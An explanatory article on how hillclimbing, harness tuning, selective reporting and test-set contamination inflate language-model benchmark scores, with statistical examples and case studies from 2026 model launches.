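# Benchmark hillclimbing and contamination in commercial language models: why leaderboard standings may stop measuring capability

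## What benchmarks and leaderboards are meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers and companies use it to compare language models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or by users' votes. Companies that sell language models quote both when they release a product, and buyers often use them to judge which model is better. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that technology executives now tell shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 college-level questions.

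Benchmarks are older than language models, and their results have influenced funding before. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-transcription benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, on which the leading AI methods did no better than simple statistics. That result helped cause a long slump in AI funding. Interest returned in 2012, after a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, a test of image classification.

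### How developers train and score a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages in building a language model. During pretraining, the model learns to predict how a text continues by processing billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. During post-training, developers refine the base model through further training on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so the reward can depend on correctness alone. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. Many commercial models are closed, meaning that companies offer them only as a service and outsiders cannot inspect the training data or the weights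 (the numbers that training adjusts).

To run a benchmark, a tester gives the model each task and applies the scoring rule to its answers. In a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, the model picks one of several answers and the tester checks it against an answer key. In a coding test, the model writes a program, or repairs an existing one as in SWE-bench, and the tester runs the code to see whether it works. In a ranking by users' votes, such as Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers to the same request, and a formula turns their choices into ratings.

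A score also depends on the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, time limits and number of attempts used to test the model. A model that gets ten tries at each problem, with full credit for one success, will usually outscore the same model with a single try. The leaderboard ranks models by their score on one benchmark or by an average of their scores on several.

### From a sample of tasks to a capability

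Buyers care about a model's rank because they infer that a higher score on those 14,042 questions means greater capability, which here is better performance on the whole class of tasks the benchmark samples, including tasks the model has never seen. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the assumption behind this inference explicit. He treats the questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions, and the score as an estimate of the average over that population.

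Few benchmarks choose their questions by random sampling. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 17.1% used any random sampling. Another 12.3% consisted entirely of data that was conveniently available. The choice of questions can matter a good deal. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score on AIME would not predict how well it handles large numbers.

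Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It uses grade-school word problems and gives a model credit when its final answer exactly matches the key. A benchmark can lack validity because its tasks are a poor test of the ability or because its scoring rule is a poor measure of performance on those tasks. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

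Even with a well-chosen sample, a score can move for reasons other than capability:

- chance, because a different draw of questions, or a second run, would have produced a somewhat different score;
- practice on the format, which helps a model that has met many tasks of the same type;
- exposure to the questions themselves, or to their answers;
- selective publication, when a company reports its good results and leaves out the others;
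- faulty questions, with wrong answers in the key or wording that allows several answers.

### How much of a score is chance

The effect of chance is the easiest of these to calculate. If a model answers a proportion p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is the typical distance between the observed score and the score the model would get on the whole class of questions. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 80% plus or minus about 3.5 points.

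Now suppose that a rival scores 81% on the same test, with five more correct answers. The error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared errors, here about 2.5 points. The rival leads by one point, but the interval runs from roughly −3.9 to +5.9, so the data are quite compatible with the rival being the weaker model.

When two models have answered the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question and computing the error of those differences. This comparison is more precise because the same questions tend to be hard for both models, and the shared difficulty cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the error in this example falls to about 1.8 points, so a one-point lead could still easily be due to chance. Under assumptions that Miller calls fictional but reasonable, a test needs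 969 questions to detect a three-point difference four times out of five. The required number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a one-point difference would take about 8,700 questions.

These figures are a best case because they assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. On DROP, one such test, Miller found that the correct standard error for Anthropic's models was about three times the naive one. Messing found in 2026 that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). A reported standard error of 1.8 points would then correspond to a true one of 3 to 4.5 points.

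Leaderboards compare many models at once, which adds a further difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that Miller's tools cover two models, while K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Twenty models form 190 pairs. If all twenty were equally able, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag nine or ten pairs as different on average, and some model would still rank first. Readers rarely get the information they need to account for this. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 16% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

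At 90% on MMLU's 14,042 questions, the standard error is about a quarter of a point, so a one-point lead is probably more than luck. A larger test gives a more precise score, but that score still includes the effects of practice, exposure, selection and bad questions.

### Practice, exposure and selection

Hillclimbing means repeatedly changing a model or its test settings and keeping whatever raises the score on a chosen benchmark. It is easy to do when developers alternate between post-training and testing, and it is not improper in itself. A change that raises the score may improve the model across the whole class of tasks the benchmark represents, or it may help with little beyond the benchmark, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

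Contamination means that test questions, answers or close copies of them are in a model's training data or available to it during the test. It can happen by accident, as when a web crawl picks up a page of test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish contamination from "training on the test task", in which developers use their knowledge of the kind of task in the test to prepare the model. They do not regard such preparation as malpractice, but it spoils comparisons because some models get more of it than others.

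Practice can have a large effect on benchmark scores. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter base model for mathematics with several versions that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by 27 points on average, but this lead nearly vanished when Wang and Heckel gave every model the same practice. Each model trained first on a single question with its answer, which taught the expected format, and then on the benchmark's questions without answers, with a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts.

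Wang and Heckel checked whether the models had adapted only to those particular questions by letting them practise on half of a test and scoring them on the other half. The two halves gave almost the same results. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system, still kept their lead, so some of the advantage was real. These were small open models, so the 27 points cannot be applied to the large commercial ones. Unfamiliarity can also make a model look worse than it is. On a benchmark of clinical decisions, base models scored poorly at first but reached an accuracy comparable to that of doctors after practice.

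Selective publication can make a model look better without changing it. A company that has run twenty benchmarks can publish only the eight on which its model leads, and every published number will be correct.

Faulty questions distort a benchmark's scores. If the answer key is wrong for 25 questions out of 500, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%. A model that scores 97% must have given the key's wrong answer at least ten times, either because it makes the same mistakes as the question writers or because the key was in its training data. Such errors matter most near saturation, when the best models score so close to a benchmark's ceiling that it no longer separates them.

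### The score and the order of models

Distorted scores can still produce an accurate ranking. If leaked questions add five points to every model's result, all the scores are too high but the order is still right. A model may rank above better ones, though, if it is the only one to gain those points.

Hardt recounts considerable evidence for the distinction from image recognition. Accuracy figures did not carry over from one dataset to another, even between similar datasets, but the order of models largely did. Models ranked much the same on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a far smaller set of tiny pictures, although thousands of papers had competed on both. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Hardt concludes that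 rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

He doubts that rankings of language models will be as stable. The ImageNet competitors all learned from the same training set, whereas each language model has its own training data, often secret, so models differ in how well they have been prepared for the test. He compares them to a weaker student who crammed for the exam and a better one who did not. Wang and Heckel found a similar effect on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, which ranked the same models quite differently until all of them had been trained for the tests, after which the rankings largely agreed.

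Hardt also worries about leaderboards that merge many tasks into one ranking, because adding weak models can change the order at the top. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by the sum of their places on two tests, and models A and B tie because each won one test and came second on the other. A weaker model C then enters and finishes between A and B on the test A won, and last on the other. B drops to third on the test A won, so A now leads overall, though neither A nor B has changed.

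### Goodhart's law

Discussions of benchmarks often cite Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he warned that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities.

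Goodhart's law describes a risk but not how the damage comes about, and several different processes go by its name. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of four. First, the measure may match the goal only imperfectly, so selecting for a high measure partly selects for the difference between the two; *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Second, the measure may match the goal over the usual range but not at extremes. Third, the measure may correlate with the goal without causing it, so raising the measure does not affect the goal. Fourth, someone may deliberately game the measure.

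Selecting for a measure can still improve the goal it stands for. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy and calculates what happens to the goal as one selects for higher values of the measure. If the goal and the discrepancy are independent, both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the goal keeps rising. When the goal's variance is three times the discrepancy's, about three quarters of each extra point on the measure is a gain in the goal. In another case, extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values of the goal, and large discrepancies tend to occur with low values of the goal. Selecting for the measure then drives the goal towards its minimum.

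*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) derives predictions from Goodhart's law by modeling people who know the formula that will score them and can alter their data at a cost. In the simplest version, the resulting error is inversely proportional to that cost, so halving the cost doubles the error. A statistician who knows the cost can correct for it and recover the original predictions. For a language model benchmark, the corresponding quantity is the cost to a developer of gaining a point without making the model more capable.

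## How developers climb a public benchmark

A developer can gain a point on a public benchmark with very little effort, even if no test question has leaked. It can test many variants of a model and report the best score, train the model on the kind of task the benchmark contains, or adjust the harness. It can then choose which results to publish.

### Choosing the best of many variants

A variant is one of several versions of a model that a developer tests before choosing which to release. Variants may differ in their training data, in their training settings or only in the random numbers that started the training run. Suppose a developer has k variants of exactly equal capability and runs them all on one benchmark. Their scores will still differ by chance, and the expected gain from publishing the highest is about

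s × √(1 − r) × E(k)

Here, s is the standard error of a single score, r is the correlation between the variants' errors, and E(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). E(k) grows slowly, from 0.56 for two draws to 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred.

In the earlier example of 80% on 500 questions, s is 1.79 points. If the developer tests 20 variants whose errors are unrelated, the expected gain is 1.79 × 1.87, or 3.3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the square root halves the gain to 1.7 points.

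The correlation is high because all the variants answer the same questions. If the 500 questions happen to be easy, every variant scores above its true level, and this shared luck does not help one variant beat another. Variants of one model also share most of their training, so they tend to fail on the same questions. Only the luck specific to each variant affects which one wins, and its standard deviation is s√(1 − r).

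In practice, variants differ in capability, so picking the top scorer also selects partly for capability. If capability varies between variants as much as the luck specific to each variant, half of the winner's lead over the average variant reflects capability. With 20 variants and a correlation of 0.75, the winner would lead by about 2.4 points, of which 1.2 would disappear, on average, in a retest on new questions. The best-known case of such selection comes from Chatbot Arena, where Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, according to a chart cited in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026), a talk by an employee of the data company Surge.

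### Reusing a test set

The formula assumes that the developer builds all its variants before testing any of them. Developers usually look at one variant's score before building the next, which weakens the statistical guarantees.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem in machine learning competitions. On the competition site Kaggle, participants submit a list of predicted labels, and the organiser replies with a score computed on hidden labels. If participants fix k submissions in advance, the largest error among their scores grows only as √(log k / n), where n is the number of hidden labels, so it is only a little larger with a thousand submissions than with a hundred. But if each submission can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow much faster, as √(k/n).

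Blum and Hardt demonstrated an attack that raises a leaderboard score without any knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each list kept agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small agreements. With 1,000 random lists and 4,000 hidden labels, the combined list should score about 61%, while the luckiest single list would score about 52.6%. The true accuracy of both is 50%. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the combined list did no better than chance on another 8,000 labels not used in the scoring.

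Their remedy, the Ladder, limits what a participant can learn from the scores:

1. The organiser keeps a record of the participant's best score so far.
2. When a new submission arrives, the organiser computes its score on the hidden labels.
3. If the new score beats the record by more than a set margin, the organiser announces it, rounded, and updates the record.
4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old record and reveals nothing about the new score.

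With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.01, the record can rise at most about a hundred times, however many submissions arrive. This limits how many different sequences of replies the organiser can give, and therefore how many different submissions those replies can lead the participant to make. The ordinary statistical bound covers all of them at once. For k submissions and n test examples, Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the best announced score grows no faster than the cube root of log(kn)/n, and that no method can do better than √(log k / n). In the version they recommend for practical use, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best earlier one.

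The danger was much smaller in a real competition. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality and found that the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, because participants had overfitted very little. The reason, they suggest, is that an analyst who uses the test only to check whether a new version clearly beats the last one is in effect already following the Ladder.

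The protection weakens when one participant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Many language model benchmarks have no organiser to limit the feedback. A developer can download the questions and answers, run the test as often as it likes and see which items its model failed. It can still follow the Ladder's rule by ignoring any improvement smaller than the standard error, but an outsider cannot tell whether it has.

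### Training for the kind of task in the test

Even a benchmark that developers never train on can shape their models. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, describe language models as the product of two optimisations. The first is the training run. In the second, companies and researchers compare finished models on benchmarks, build on the winners and abandon the rest. Some of this selection happens before publication, when designers fine-tune a model until it passes. Chemla and Nefdt therefore call benchmarks "implicit objective functions". They see no problem with this for engineering, where the aim is to find the most effective model, but they object when scientists infer that a model which passes a grammar test must have learned the grammar from ordinary text alone.

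Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list several more direct forms of training on the test task that developers have described in their technical reports. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 added examples of instructions and answers to the pretraining data. StabilityAI reworded part of the data for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the mixture of pretraining data for Gemma and Llama 3 after extensive trials on benchmarks.

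To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because technical reports began to mention such practices around then. They then fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + b

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and b is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computing power. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

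The researchers then trained every model on the same task-specific data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little. The remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

This result alone does not prove that practice explains the newer models' advantage, since fine-tuning might have hidden some other improvement. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the advantage by training copies of the older models on the practice data. The copies gained a lead over the originals similar to that of the newer models, and giving both groups further practice removed that lead.

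The researchers also changed the format of the questions. On the ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks, the model does not see a list of options; the tester checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage in this format, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with four options to choose from. When the researchers ran MMLU without listing the options, the advantage disappeared. The newer models were mostly better at multiple choice. This counts against leaked questions as the main explanation, because the questions were the same in both formats.

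Equal practice also changed the rankings. The 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and the largest moves were 21 and 16 places. The apparent gain since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of computing power shrank to a sixth of its original size. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) propose making equal practice a standard part of benchmarking to reduce contradictions between benchmarks meant to test similar skills. The method needs suitable practice data and permission to train each model, so outsiders can seldom apply it to closed models.

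Developers now also train models on tasks that a computer can check, often in simulated workplaces or command-line environments. In Wang and Heckel's 2026 experiment, giving models equal practice nearly removed a 27-point lead, which suggests that familiarity still matters for models trained this way.

Checks for leaked questions do not measure this familiarity. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes how developers compared each of 1,535 training tasks for command-line AI agents with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a comparison can find a copied or paraphrased task, but a new task that needs the same tools, file layout and style of answer would correctly pass and still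 be good practice for the test.

Practice can also teach a model the unstated requirements of the program that grades its answers. Heiner describes a task from AutomationBench, which tests agents on office software, where the checker accepts a phone number in only one format and the instructions don't specify which. Anthropic's Haiku and its much stronger Fable both scored 20% on this task, though by Heiner's account Fable did the work correctly 80% of the time. A developer could raise Fable's score from 20% to 80% just by training it to write phone numbers in the expected format.

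OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the September 2026 model scored 41.4% overall on AutomationBench, compared with 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company attributes Astra's skill at office work partly to "targeted training for professional environments". Such training could improve the model broadly, make it familiar with this type of test, or both, and the two scores cannot be used to determine how much each contributed.

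### Tuning the harness

A developer can also raise a score without changing the model's weights. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that benchmarks for coding agents combine the model, the harness and the computing environment in one number. A reader therefore cannot tell which of them improved. Marie (2026) reports in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the researchers behind SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software, raised the score of an unchanged GPT-4 Turbo by 10.7 points.

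The effect was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model receives no instructions and must work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, gives every model the same minimal harness.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% with this harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes the low score to how the harness handled the model's history. It discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues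 that the higher score better reflects what customers get because its own products use both settings.

When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The "provider adapter" is a harness that uses OpenAI's two settings.

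| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At every effort level, changing the harness raised the score by at least 35 points. With the adapter, the effort setting made little difference to the score, but it did affect which number was published. OpenAI notes under its launch tables that each score is the highest at any effort level, so it published 99.9%, from the "high" setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%. That figure is the score at maximum effort. Choosing the best of six settings after seeing the results is a small instance of the best-of-k problem.

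The comparison with other models was much more misleading. In its launch table, OpenAI printed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which were both tested on the standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra ran with a different harness and said the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement over Sol's 7.8%. TNW acknowledged that its launch coverage had repeated the mismatched figures.

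Opus 5 also does far better with another harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 completed every level with the company's general-purpose harness and scored 99.95%. The difference between 99.9% and 30.2% in OpenAI's table is therefore weak evidence of which model is better at these games.

ARC Prize defends both harnesses because the standard one shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. The foundation now publishes both results with labels. A buyer who will use Astra through OpenAI's own software has good reason to prefer the adapter score, as long as the rival's score comes from an equally suitable harness.

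OpenAI discloses several smaller adjustments in its footnotes. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, it gave Astra an extra instruction to write clean code, follow the project's conventions and avoid needless test files. OpenAI says it did not optimise the wording for the test and that the instruction resembles one in Codex, its coding product. Even with this help, Astra scored 64.5% on the extended version, slightly below Claude Fable 5's 64.9%. On ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, OpenAI removed the six-hour limit for its own models but judged that this made little difference.

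Limits on the length of a test can matter more. OpenAI reported that Sol scored 5.5% on a set of recent browser vulnerabilities and explained that the benchmark's limit of 300 turns had lowered the score. With similar settings but fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%.

Outsiders can sometimes check such claims by repeating the test. Reiter's *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* recounts that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than the company had reported. Reiter blames changes to the test set-up that OpenAI could perhaps justify but that ruined comparisons with other systems. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that its researchers reproduced OpenAI's figures for a later model, GPT-5.4, using OpenAI's Codex harness. A company's score can thus be accurate and repeatable but still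 not comparable with a rival's.

### What the launches of September 2026 printed

Four companies released major models in the first days of September 2026, all with results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software tasks. In the launch figures Marie collected, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. The top three are within 1.7 points of one another. In the earlier example, a developer could expect to gain that much by choosing the best of 20 equally capable variants.

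Google and Meta compared results for their own new models with competitors' scores from DeepSWE's official leaderboard, so these four numbers did not come from a single controlled experiment. Epoch AI describes the leaderboard as running every model four times through the same harness at a stated effort level. Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting a public score if the conditions match, but he worries that a company may search for the best configuration for its own model and use older results or lower effort settings for its rivals.

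Companies also published very different scores for the same model on benchmarks with the same name. Marie gives the figures below from Anthropic and Meta, and the others are from OpenAI's announcement.

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% | 18.1% |

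OpenAI's notes explain part of the disagreement on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading, while OpenAI used the official settings on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. Google copied Anthropic's score of 75.4%. On AutomationBench, combining Meta's table with OpenAI's would make Sol, at 46.7%, look better than its successor Astra, at 41.4%, although Astra's score is more than double Sol's in OpenAI's own table.

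The choice of which models to include can decide which one appears to lead. OpenAI's tables omit Muse Spark 1.3, whose published DeepSWE score was higher than Astra's. Anthropic released its new model in two forms, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as configurations of one model with different safeguards. TechSpot reported that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the generally available Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Astra scored 57.9%. OpenAI listed Fable's score, a reasonable choice for most buyers, so Astra came first. For ExploitGym, OpenAI used results from Mythos instead.

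Some differences in these tables are too large to be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench Science, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, with a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, according to figures from Anthropic that Vellum reproduces. But if Terminal-Bench 4.0 is about as precise, Astra's 2.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI published unfavourable comparisons too. Its tables show Astra scoring 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, while Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Astra is also behind on two indexes compiled by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. But a reader cannot know how many other benchmarks a company ran and left out.

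OpenAI also revised several scores after publishing the announcement on September 3, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. TNW describes five of the changes that Forlini found in archived copies. OpenAI changed Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test from 4.2% to 2% and back. It lowered Fable 5.1's score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath from 87.8% to 78%, then raised it to 83%. It also raised two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark, though TNW judged that most of the revisions favoured OpenAI.

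Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, called this "benchmaxxing", by which they mean repeating an evaluation under different conditions until the number improves. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI also gave a more innocent explanation, saying that scores often move in the last hours before a launch because the model, the harness and the grading are still changing. He proposed that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published figure, which would help readers tell a correction from a search for a better result.

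### Telling a general gain from a narrow one

Training for a test can build real skill. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to training at altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to prepare. Practice on multiple-choice questions benefits a customer who needs a model to answer them. It should matter less to a customer who plans to fine-tune the model on company data, because the experiments with equal practice suggest that a less prepared model would catch up.

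Efficiency can also improve. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters performed about as well as Llama 2 with 70 billion. The two models took similar amounts of computing power to pretrain, but the smaller one needs much less to run.

Different tests can expose different kinds of narrow gain. A lead that came from picking the variant with the luckiest score should disappear when that variant answers new questions. A lead that came from training on a format should shrink when the tester changes the format or gives every model the same training on it. If the harness produced the lead, rival models should catch up when they run in a harness that suits them equally well. A general gain should survive all these changes and appear in work that no benchmark covers.

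Companies run some of these checks themselves. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses old software vulnerabilities, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have benefited from exposure to them. It built a new version from 20 serious vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits. Both models did far worse than on the original, where Sol had scored 78.5%, but Astra kept a large lead. OpenAI cautions that some of the new vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so the drop does not measure how much exposure had raised the original scores.

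OpenAI also reports progress on its own private tests. On a set of database migration tasks, for instance, Astra scored 63.9% and Sol 42.7%. Such tests are useful to a developer because rivals cannot train on them and their questions are less likely to leak. But a developer can still hillclimb on an internal test, selecting and tuning against it as easily as against a public one. Internal tests are also hard for outsiders to judge. Reuel and Hardy complained that OpenAI's documentation of its internal test of false statements did not even give the number of questions.

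Independent results for Astra are mixed. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, it scored 61.2 and Sol scored 60.9. TNW reports that Astra improved greatly on some parts of the index, including making fewer false statements, but got worse on others, such as long documents and scientific programming. Its work in mathematics is stronger evidence of a general gain. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. That problem had no answer key, so practice on a test's format cannot explain the result.

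The most direct check for everyday work is to ask people who would use the output. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four open-source maintainers review 296 AI-written code changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of the human-written changes, and METR used this figure to adjust for their inconsistency. After the adjustment, their approval rate for the AI's changes was still about 24 points lower than the models' SWE-bench scores.

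That difference alone does not show hillclimbing, because automated tests may miss code quality problems even if nobody has optimised for the tests. The trend across successive models would be more informative. Heiner describes a pattern in which benchmark scores and human ratings first rise together, then the ratings level off and finally fall while the scores keep rising. A developer that regularly collects both can see when they diverge and stop optimising for the benchmark. Heiner thinks marketing pressure and internal incentives often keep companies optimising past that point.

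## How test questions enter training data and how much they raise scores

Contamination can raise a score without any hillclimbing. Measuring how many points it added takes an experiment, because finding a test question in the training data is not enough to tell.

### Routes into the training data

Most benchmarks are public files, and developers collect nearly all the text they can get. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how copies of a new benchmark soon turn up in code repositories, discussion forums and datasets assembled from other datasets. A developer that excludes the original file may therefore still collect a copy. Restricting access to the original only partly solves the problem, because questions can also spread through distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs.

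*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports that for a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half of the test material potentially overlapped with the training data. The Children's Book Test and four tests built from Wikipedia were almost entirely in the data, so OpenAI left out their results. A benchmark can also overlap with training data collected before its release. PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, came out after OpenAI had assembled its training data, but the data already contained some of the web pages that PIQA's question writers had used.

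Whole test files can also enter training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models some solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with other questions from the same test, none of which were in its input. In MMLU's algebra section, it produced the next three questions in order, with options and correct answers. On the programming test HumanEval, it copied the misspelling "examble". It reproduced 96.3% of the HumanEval problems with their reference solutions and 85.4% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test, with their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. Forum posts that quote single questions would hardly teach a model the order of a test, so ERNIE's training data probably included the test files, though the experiment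 cannot show whether Baidu knew.

Tests for AI agents use hidden grading code, which can also leak. The same researchers ran Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. On nine tasks, the model stated requirements that appear only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor did so on one. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. These cases are weaker evidence of a leak than a recited test question, because a model might guess a conventional requirement like this one and because an automatic judge counted the cases.

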